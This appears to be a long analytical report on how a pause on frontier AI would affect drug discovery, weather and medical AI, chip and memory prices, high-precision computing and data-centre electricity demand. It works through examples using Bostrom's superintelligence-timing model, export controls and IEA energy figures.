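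In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trials of drugs that AI-focused companies had discovered. Between 80 and 90% of the drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the average, though few had reached that phase. AI therefore seems good at designing safe molecules, but it has not yet proved better at choosing the right biological target.

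### An illustration of the bottleneck

The economist Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. The example below uses assumed trial times and success rates to show why the remaining tasks matter so much for drugs.

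Suppose that discovering a drug takes 4 years, the middle of the usual range, and that trials and regulatory review take another 8. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4:

4 / 10 + 8 = 8.4 years

The tenfold speed-up in discovery would cut the total time by 30%. Even if discovery were instant, the remaining stages would take 8 years. With discovery taking 18 months, as it did at Insilico, the total would be 9.5 years. If other companies could match that with existing specialised tools, the tenfold speed-up would save only 1.1 years more.

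Success rates may matter more. Suppose that half of drugs pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, 60% of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of the rest:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 8.1%

If better AI chose targets well enough to double the phase 2 success rate to 60%, the overall success rate would also double, to 16.2%. The table compares this improvement with faster discovery for a research programme that starts today and sends 12 drugs a year into trials once discovery is complete.

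| Change | Years until the first approvals | Approvals per year after that | Approvals within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.97 | 7.8 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 8.4 | 0.97 | 11.3 |
| Phase 2 success doubled | 12 | 1.94 | 15.6 |
| Both | 8.4 | 1.94 | 22.6 |
| Both, and trials and review take half as long | 4.4 | 1.94 | 30.3 |

Over 20 years, doubling the phase 2 success rate adds more than twice as many drugs as faster discovery does. Faster discovery is still better for patients who cannot wait, because it produces more drugs during the first 15 years or so.

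The result depends heavily on the limit of 12 drugs a year. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates and hospitals could test them all, approvals would rise to almost ten a year even if success rates did not improve. That would require about ten times as many patients, trial staff and dollars, and some rare diseases do not have enough patients. Amodei's forecast assumes that a lot of work can happen in parallel, which is easier to arrange in a data centre than in hospitals.

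A freeze would therefore harm patients most if more capable AI could make drugs much more likely to succeed in phase 2 trials. Drugs often fail there because scientists were wrong about what causes the disease. A model that could connect findings from thousands of papers might help scientists avoid some of those mistakes. But if the necessary findings do not exist yet, someone first has to produce them in a laboratory or hospital.

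### How long the delay could be

The length of a freeze matters as much as the power of the AI it prevents. Suppose Amodei is right that a cure human scientists would need 50 years to find would take 5 once powerful AI exists. If such AI were about to arrive, a two-year freeze would move the cure from year 5 to year 7. A permanent freeze would move it to year 50, or somewhat earlier if specialised tools kept improving. MIRI's proposed treaty could last for decades, so it could delay cures for much longer than the temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

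If the critics are right, both delays would be shorter. If slow experiments and trials meant that the same cure would still take 40 years with powerful AI, a permanent freeze would delay it by 10 years instead of 45. A temporary freeze would delay it by no more than about the length of the freeze, provided that researchers and investors came back afterwards.

### Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

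In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) weighs the lives that would be lost to such a delay against the risk that AI kills everyone. His argument is about superintelligence that could cure ageing, so it does not apply to the specialised tools that doctors and biologists use today.

Bostrom's model maximises the expected remaining years of life of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

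(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is this high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Slow clinical trials would barely change the 97% limit. Suppose treatments for ageing took ten years to reach people after a successful launch. At today's average death rate, about 22% of people alive at the launch would die in that time, but the survivors would gain so much that the limit would fall only to about 96%. The critics' doubts matter much more if they are about whether AI would ever defeat ageing.

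Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In this version, the death rate before launch is m₀ = 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch it is m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.105 if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or less, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

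| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The formula balances deaths during the wait against the reduction in risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the wait ends when the risk reaches about 19%. Another year would then reduce it by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in that year, and most of them would have survived a launch. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile.

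More detailed versions of the model change these times. In the basic model, the best wait is longer for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. An earlier launch becomes more attractive if life after superintelligence would also be much better. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. In many versions, the best plan is therefore to move quickly until that point and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A freeze today would come earlier than that pause.

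One objection is that the model counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and including them would favour much more caution. Bostrom leaves that question for later work. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says other important factors also affect the best timing.

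People may also care about more than how long they live. Bostrom expects those who are old or ill to gain most from an early launch. Pierson carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40, and has had her ovaries removed because of it. Transformer reports that she would still "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allowed society to approach AI more carefully.

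The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, 58, finds the push for speed itself "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that a wiser world would restrain AI considerably, even though this could delay benefits to people alive today. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments at least to build the ability to slow AI development in case survival depends on it.

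Bostrom does not claim the model is enough to decide what governments should do. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into less careful countries or become permanent. Carlsmith shares some of these worries, especially that international controls could concentrate power.

The model also doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, although this could change the answer a great deal. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait now. Specialised AI that improved medicine during a freeze would therefore strengthen the case for a longer one. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass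 trials and then reach patients around the world.

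## Would specialised fields lose chips, money and people, or gain them?

A halt to frontier AI would probably make chips cheaper and experienced researchers easier to hire, but specialised fields could also lose some of the funding they get from AI companies. Weather forecasters and developers of software that reads medical scans need so few chips that lower prices would help them only a little. They would lose more than they saved on chips if a company such as Google stopped funding their kind of research. Biologists who train very large models would benefit more from cheaper chips.

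### What frontier AI pays for

Chipmakers recover the cost of designing a new AI chip mainly from frontier developers and the cloud companies that serve them. A weather centre that rents the same chip pays a tiny share of that cost. AI companies also write much of the software that specialised models use. Google created JAX, which GraphCast uses, and Meta created PyTorch, which AIFS uses. Both are free to copy, so they would remain available in a halt, but someone would still have to adapt them to new chips.

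Alphabet's funding of Google DeepMind is the best-known case of a company paying for science that brought in little money at first. In 2019, while DeepMind's researchers were working on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind lost £477 million and Alphabet, its parent company, wrote off a £1.1 billion loan. General-purpose AI did not pay for this, since ChatGPT did not exist yet and Alphabet earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising. A ban on new frontier models would leave most of its advertising income in place. Google also has a business reason to continue its weather research, because it uses WeatherNext forecasts in its search and maps.

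A company's interest in frontier AI can also lead it to stop funding science. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Meta had disbanded the team behind ESMFold, a fast rival to AlphaFold, as it turned towards commercial AI. Former members founded EvolutionaryScale, raised $142 million and built ESM3. In 2025 the team joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, whose fortune is mostly in Meta shares. The research continued, but it still relied on money from the technology industry.

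Private investors fund specialised AI too. In 2025, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $600 million. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million that year to develop AI for materials science. Both raised the money during the AI boom, and some of it might not have been available without the excitement about general-purpose AI.

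### Would a pause cause an AI winter?

The essayist wolajacy warns that a pause would bring on an "AI winter", and AI has been through such slumps before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI research in a report for Britain's science funding council, and most AI work at British universities lost its funding. In the late 1980s the market for Lisp machines, computers made for AI programs, collapsed, and many companies failed.

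Work on narrow systems continued between AI booms. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built neural networks that read handwritten cheques, and American banks used them widely. In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, although later studies found that such early programs did little to improve radiologists' accuracy. Another AI winter would therefore be unlikely to end specialised AI. It would do more damage to the development of new methods, since neural networks had few supporters for much of the period between booms.

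The earlier slumps came after AI failed to do what its supporters had promised. In a pause, today's products would still work and customers would still pay for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter of 2026. But investors have also paid for the prospect of much better models, and a ban would remove that prospect. Some opponents of a pause doubt it would ever end, since governments rarely lift bans of this kind. Investors who expected a permanent ban would leave sooner.

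*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. Companies rush to invest early and together invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. By that estimate, investment could fall by a third before society lost anything useful. But the paper does not model a ban, which might also stop useful spending. It finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that one company's failure can spread to others through debts and shareholdings. A halt now would end a smaller boom than a halt after several more years of borrowing.

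A bust would at least leave equipment behind. Telecom companies that failed after the dotcom boom left large amounts of unused fibre-optic cable, which later internet companies could rent cheaply. Chips age much faster than cable, and their owners often write them off over about six years. Universities and hospitals might get a few years of cheap computing before they needed new chips.

Investors reacted to a milder possibility in September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the idea. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the next trading day, cutting its market value by about $177 billion. Shares in ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 7.3%, perhaps because investors feared the industry would build fewer factories.

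These losses were modest. Nvidia had gained about $442 billion in one day in August, after it forecast strong growth. Investors interviewed for Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected little lasting effect. Billy Leung, an investment strategist, told the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (2026) that an agreement among three chief executives would not really change spending on chips and power, and might even help companies start earning from what they had already built. But any company could have ignored that agreement, and a legal ban would probably frighten investors much more.

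### Chips and memory

Frontier developers compete with everyone else for chips. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The table applies both prices to the earlier estimates of training compute, assuming each model trained on H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $1.70 | Cost at $2.35 |
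|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mammogram reader | 6 × 10^20 | 420 | $700 | $1,000 |
| GraphCast | 8.5 × 10^21 | 6,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 39,000 | $66,000 | $91,000 |
| WeatherNext 3, one copy | 1.4 × 10^23 | 98,000 | $167,000 | $231,000 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | $2.6 million | $3.6 million |

Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Suppose a weather team of ten costs $2 million a year and uses 100 times as much computing as GraphCast's final run. Its chips would cost about $1.4 million at the higher price and $1 million at the lower one, so returning to the lower price would cut the team's total costs by about 11%. In the simple model used earlier, a similar saving put the barely dependent field about 6% ahead. Google could erase that gain by closing its weather laboratory.

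Chips can also be hard to get at any price. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or similar chips had none left. Large AI laboratories were signing contracts for four or five years and renewing their leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Some smaller companies agreed to pay more than 20% in advance. A university group with a three-year grant could rarely agree to such terms.

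The shortage is worst for the newest chips. In the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks the prices that cloud companies advertise, the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. That is a smaller increase than the 38% SemiAnalysis found, which may be because the group includes cheaper chips and advertised prices often lag behind those in private contracts. Specialised developers who can use older chips have therefore avoided the steepest increases.

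Competition for memory is harder to avoid, since every computer needs memory. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types were on course to be four to five times as high as a year before, according to SemiAnalysis. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which take up much more factory capacity per bit than ordinary memory does. So a hospital that buys a server to store scans is competing with frontier laboratories for memory, even if it never trains a model.

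The number of chips a freeze would release depends on how laboratories use them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for customers. At those proportions, a complete stop to research would release most of a laboratory's chips. The share that serves customers has probably grown since then, given that SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand in 2026 to AI agents and to people generating images and video. That demand would continue under a freeze, and companies could use their idle research chips to meet it. Chip prices might therefore fall much less than one would expect from a halt in training.

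### Universities and researchers

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that almost 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Pay is one reason. In 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would be more than two-thirds of what EvolutionaryScale raised to build ESM3.

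Limited computing is another reason for researchers to leave academia. In 2024, before the 2026 shortage, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers and found that only about 10% could use H100 chips. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower.

Governments can reduce this gap without restricting anyone. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. At 40% of top speed, the whole machine could repeat the training of the largest Evo 2 model in about 12 days. But hundreds of British research groups have to share it.

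A freeze on frontier models would probably bring some researchers back to science, though the founders of EvolutionaryScale and Periodic Labs made that move without a freeze. Others would go to finance or ordinary software companies, which can pay more than a hospital or a weather service. A specialist in language models also would not immediately replace a doctor or a meteorologist, because knowledge of disease or clouds takes years to learn.

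### Chips that are losing high-precision arithmetic

The boom affects the design of chips as well as their price. Most physics programs store numbers in 64 bits, a format called double precision or FP64, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, because a small error in one of millions of weights rarely matters. Developers now train and run them with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number.

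A climate calculation shows why physics needs the extra digits. Suppose a program stores a temperature of 288 kelvin, or about 15°C, and adds 0.00001 degrees every six hours. Over the 108,000 steps to 2100, that should produce 1.1 degrees of warming. With 32 bits, the possible values near 288 are about 0.00003 apart, so the program rounds every result back to 288 and the warming never appears. With 64 bits, the gap is less than a ten-trillionth of a degree. In a common 8-bit format, the next value after 288 is 320.

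Programmers can avoid many such errors, and ECMWF has run its daily physics-based forecasts mostly in 32 bits since 2021. Many other simulations still depend on FP64, which Nvidia's chips have largely stopped improving at:

| Nvidia chip | Native FP64 speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed divided by FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 34, or 67 for matrix multiplication | 2,000 | 30 |
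| B200 (2024) | 40 | 4,500 | 110 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

The B300 lost nearly all of its FP64 speed. Nvidia gave it up for faster 4-bit arithmetic, which suits language models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin restores much of that speed, but its native FP64 speed is still slightly below that of the four-year-old H100 (TechBriefly, 2026).

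Nvidia's answer is to imitate FP64 with the fast low-precision parts of the chip. The usual method, called the Ozaki scheme, splits a calculation with long numbers into many calculations with short ones. One version uses remainders. To multiply 23 by 34, a computer can divide both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only what is left over:

| Divide by | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 34 | Remainder of their product |
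|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves the remainders 5, 1 and 2 is 782, which is the correct answer. The largest multiplication the computer had to do was 10 by 8. Real programs do this for whole tables of numbers, called matrices, and typically need 12 to 16 divisors to match FP64. NVIDIA has added such methods to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix calculations, and Rubin can reportedly reach 200 trillion operations per second this way.

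Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. On a B200, it multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows about 3.7 times as fast as native FP64, but was about ten times slower on matrices with 512 rows. For the largest matrices, it needed about three times as much memory. It also lost accuracy when the sizes of the numbers in a matrix varied enormously.

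The bigger problem is that most physics programs do not spend their time multiplying large matrices. Of the 11 programs and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, only one did, and they estimate that the method suits less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, Nvidia's main rival, which plans to sell a chip with strong FP64 in 2027. Their sample also includes no weather or climate model. But AMD's MI455X, a chip for AI, performs only 5 trillion FP64 operations per second, so Nvidia is not alone in neglecting FP64.

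Matsuoka (2026), who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, takes the opposite view in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. He argues that programmers can rewrite most of the important calculations as 8-bit matrix multiplications. He estimates that this could raise the B300's effective FP64 speed from 1.3 to about 135 trillion operations per second. These figures are upper limits from a model, and measurements are still to come. He concedes that the method falls well short on one major calculation, the three-dimensional Fourier transform.

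Rewriting programs also takes people. In *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a discussion among Fortran programmers, Stefano worries about the effort this would demand of very small scientific teams.

AI weather models and scan readers do not need FP64, but the physics programs that supply training data for weather and climate AI may need it. ECMWF runs its physics on conventional processors, so the change in AI chips does not affect its current forecasts. The change matters more to climate scientists who hope to move their programs to GPUs and run more simulations.

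A freeze on frontier models would not quickly bring FP64 back, because companies would still buy chips to run existing language models, which use low-precision numbers. Government orders are more likely to help. NVIDIA is selling Rubin systems with up to 144 chips to scientific centres in Germany and the United States, and advertises their native FP64 speed (NVIDIA, 2026). If frontier demand fell, such customers would make up a larger share of sales, but they would also have to cover more of the cost of each new design.

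### Would a narrow pause move effort into biology and materials?

Some supporters of a narrow pause expect it to speed up biology. They would forbid only work on recursive self-improvement and leave AI for biology, materials and mathematics unrestricted. They argue that a model gets good at a task mainly because its developer has paid for data and practice exercises in that task. Frontier laboratories now spend heavily on exercises in programming and AI research. If a law stopped that spending, they could put the money into other sciences, and they would have less reason to break the law because they would still have a profitable business. Without a pause, laboratories racing to automate their own research could outbid everyone else for chips.

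The same supporters accept that science would eventually be less advanced than if general-purpose AI had kept improving. They also expect companies to test the limits of such a ban, for example by claiming that practice in AI research was meant to help biology.

The argument holds only if the money would stay in AI and go to science. The September share prices give some reason to doubt that. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the day Nvidia fell, as investors picked out companies that could profit by cutting their spending on AI. Those investors seem to have expected some of the savings to become profits. If they were right, that money would go to shareholders.

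Money that stayed in AI would tend to go to products with paying customers. Programming assistants and image generators earn revenue within months, while a new drug usually takes more than a decade to reach patients. In the Bank for International Settlements' model, companies invest so much in frontier AI because they hope to become one of a few dominant suppliers. No single drug or material offers a comparable reward, so biology might not attract spending on the same scale.

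Even a small share of the money could make a large difference to a small field. Securities Times reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. One per cent of that is $650 million, more than Isomorphic Labs raised in 2025. The earlier comparison of biology models suggested that biologists would gain most if companies spent the money on laboratory experiments instead of larger training runs.

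Governments could make this shift more likely. They could buy computing time while prices were low and give it to scientists, or require companies to fund research in return for a licence. The type of restriction also matters. Cheaper chips would be of little use to biologists whose next models exceeded the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, whereas a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would let them use the chips it freed.

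### US chip controls on China as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of how limits aimed at frontier AI affect other fields. However, they make chips scarcer in China, whereas a halt could make them more plentiful. Unlike a halt, they also allow Chinese companies to keep building general-purpose models.

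The controls have made frontier work harder. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank that supports the controls, cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek still built strong models, which CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes partly to failures in the early controls and partly to technical advances.

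Chinese weather AI has stayed among the best in the world. CTech's *China’s AI weather models are challenging the old forecasting order* names FengWu, Pangu and FuXi among the handful of leading models. In 2025 China was publicly testing 14 AI weather models, one of which Nvidia had helped develop, according to The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025).

The small size of weather models probably explains much of this. FengWu's developers trained it on 32 A100s for 17 days, or about 13,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours, on faster chips, to train V3, the base model for R1. Unlike a frontier laboratory, a weather laboratory can manage with chips it bought before the controls. Chinese medical imaging has also kept advancing, as Alibaba's RADAR shows.

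FengWu and RADAR show that weather and medical AI can stay competitive when chips are scarce, but both systems might have been better, or appeared sooner, with unrestricted chips. No well-known study has measured how much the controls slowed Chinese AI in these fields.

Some side effects may even have helped medicine. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories then shared openly. By March 2025, hundreds of Chinese hospitals had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's open models, a pace that some doctors thought unsafe.

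Restrictions could also hurt specialised fields later by changing which chips are made. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* describes a move towards custom chips, which run certain AI tasks efficiently but are less flexible than GPUs. Scientists often need model designs that differ from those of language models, such as GraphCast's mesh or Evo 2's method for long stretches of DNA, and a chip made for chatbots may run these designs poorly.

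DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals responded to the controls by making general-purpose models more efficient, so the controls also offer little evidence that companies turn to science when frontier AI becomes harder to build. They might have chosen differently if a law had banned such models, but companies that can still sell a general-purpose model have a strong reason to keep building one.

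## How much electricity and data centre capacity does AI need, and for which uses?

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and those that focus on AI use roughly a third of that. Most of AI's electricity goes to running models for users, so a limit on frontier training alone would save less than 0.3% of the world's supply. Weather models and other scientific systems need very little by comparison. Data centres can still strain individual towns or power grids, and hundreds of American towns and counties have paused new ones. These pauses could affect specialised AI in ways that a limit on frontier training would not.

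### Totals and projections

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a data centre as a building that houses and runs large computer systems. AI depends on these buildings, as do email, films and bank records. Their electricity use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to supply roughly 100,000 American homes for a year.

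The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used global figures. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%.

The part due to AI follows from two growth rates in Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by an IEA analyst. Between 2025 and 2030, consumption triples in data centres optimised for AI and rises by 40% in conventional ones. If A and C stand for their consumption in 2025:

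A + C = 485

3A + 1.4C = 950

This gives about 170 TWh for A. Because "triples" is rounded, the true value could be from about 150 to 190 TWh. The estimate also leaves out AI that runs in conventional data centres and includes some non-AI work in AI data centres.

| Data centres | Recent use (TWh) | 2030 projection (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| World, all | 485 (2025) | 950 |
| World, AI-focused | about 170 (2025) | about 510 |
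| World, conventional | about 315 (2025) | about 440 |
| United States, all | 192 (2024) | 649, with a range of 521 to 843 |

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. The report, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, gives a range of 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030.

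The IEA and Berkeley projections do not fit together well. If American data centres used 649 of the world's 950 TWh, the rest of the world would use only 301 TWh, about a third more than in 2024. In early 2025, the IEA projected about 430 TWh for the United States. Either the global total will be higher than the IEA expects, or the American total will be lower than the Berkeley estimate.

Most growth in electricity demand comes from sources other than data centres. *The IEA Weighs in*, an article by a reviewer of the agency's first AI report, quotes its new report as attributing less than 10% of global growth up to 2030 to data centres. In 2025 the IEA expected industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles each to add more than data centres. The data centre share is far higher in the United States, at 33% from 2024 to 2030 according to Smith and colleagues and almost half according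 to the IEA. Smith and colleagues' share is lower, even though their estimate for data centres is higher, because they rely on a forecast in which all other American demand grows by 24%.

### Where the electricity goes

Training a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for months, but people then use the model for years. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA's report as finding that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference" (running finished models).

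A typical chatbot query takes little energy, about 0.34 watt-hours with a frontier model, and the IEA reports that the energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Total demand depends on whether these uses grow faster than efficiency improves.

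Servers also draw power when idle. A company that serves the public needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so many are little used at night. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and that servers running models for users will operate at 20% of their computing capacity in 2030, compared with 80% for training servers.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Take a server rated at 10 kilowatts whose draw rises evenly with its workload:

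- Training: 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 kilowatts
- Running models for users: 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 kilowatts

The second server would draw 2 kilowatts even when idle, which is more than half of the electricity it uses. When Smith and colleagues raised both the idle draw and the workload of these servers to 30%, their estimate for 2030 rose by 21%, to 782 TWh. This was the largest effect of any single change they tested.

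Data centres also use electricity for cooling and other building needs. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and losses add 20% to the computers' energy use.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

Nobody has measured AI's total electricity use directly, so Smith and colleagues estimate it from the number of chips that manufacturers ship. They estimate how many of those chips are still switched on and how much power each one draws. They then add the power drawn by storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment.

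Each step involves guesswork, because companies disclose so little. Market analysts often estimate the number of chips from a manufacturer's revenue and a guess at the average price. The chips Google, Meta and Amazon design for themselves are even harder to count, because the firms that make them don't usually report how many each customer receives. The Berkeley team had no data on how many of these chips went abroad, so its main estimate places all of them in the United States, although Google also runs some in Asia and Europe. Forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 have fallen by as much as half from one release to another, partly because buyers are choosing fewer but more powerful chips.

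The workload of a server that runs models for users is also a commercial secret. Operators could easily share this information, and the IEA has asked for more systematic disclosure.

### A weather model, a frontier model and a chatbot

WeatherNext 3, Google's newest weather model, needs more computing than any other weather model covered here, so it gives a cautious comparison. The calculation makes these assumptions:

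- An H100 chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The chips that run WeatherNext 3 draw the same.
- Training the weather model takes 98,000 H100-hours for each of its two copies, as estimated earlier from its training compute.
- A full set of 64 forecasts every hour keeps 27 chips busy all year.
- The frontier model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 25 times as much as GPT-4 probably did. Companies rarely publish this figure. On H100s at 40% of top speed, that comes to about 347 million H100-hours.
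- The chatbot answers 2.5 billion messages a day, the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in mid-2025, at 0.34 watt-hours each.

| Use | Calculation | Energy (GWh, or million kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weather model | 2 × 98,000 hours × 1.5 kW | 0.29 |
| Running it for a year | 27 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.5 kW | 0.35 |
| One frontier training run | 347 million hours × 1.5 kW | 520 |
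| A chatbot for a year, short text answers only | 2.5 billion × 365 × 0.34 Wh | 310 |
| The same chatbot, if 5% of requests take 200 times the energy | 310 × 10.95 | 3,400 |

The frontier training run uses as much electricity as training 800 weather models of this size and running each for a year. Newer chips would lower the frontier figure and a larger model would raise it. The table also leaves out the experiments before the final training run for both models, but none of this would close the gap. The last row matters more for AI's total demand, because if a small share of the chatbot's work were agentic, its yearly electricity use could be several times that of the training run.

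Nobody knows how much of AI's electricity goes to specialised systems, because the estimates divide data centres by equipment and by training and inference, without separating medicine or weather from other uses. Science probably accounts for a very small share. By the same method, the final training run of the largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 would use about 2.3 GWh. A hundred such runs and a hundred weather models would together use about 0.3 TWh, or 0.2% of the AI-focused total. Even if experiments increased this tenfold, it would stay below 2%.

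Specialised AI is much bigger if it includes systems outside medicine and climate. Smith and colleagues report that 27% of the AI chips shipped in 2024 were custom designs, and that Meta's chips were one of the two largest groups. Meta designed them mainly to rank posts and advertisements. Ranking systems do one job, as scan readers do, and may use far more electricity than all of medical AI.

### Bills, grid queues, water and gas

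A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. If the local grid has power to spare, the operator helps pay for lines and power stations that already exist. If supply is tight, the utility has to build more, and other customers may share the cost. Kauf compares prices and demand from 2019 to 2024 across American states, Europe and Asia, and concludes that growing demand does not necessarily raise the price per unit.

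The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to pay power stations to be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction, nearly two-thirds of the total. That is about $140 per person for the year, although businesses pay part of it.

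The Texas Tribune reports that the Texas grid operator is tracking requests from more than 1,800 projects to connect 474 gigawatts (GW), over five times the grid's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott says data centres make up about 90% of the new requests. Most of these projects will probably never open. By the Berkeley estimate, all American data centres will need about 148 GW of connections in 2030, less than a third of the Texas queue. Speculative requests still do harm, because grid planners cannot tell which projects to build for and serious projects wait behind speculative ones.

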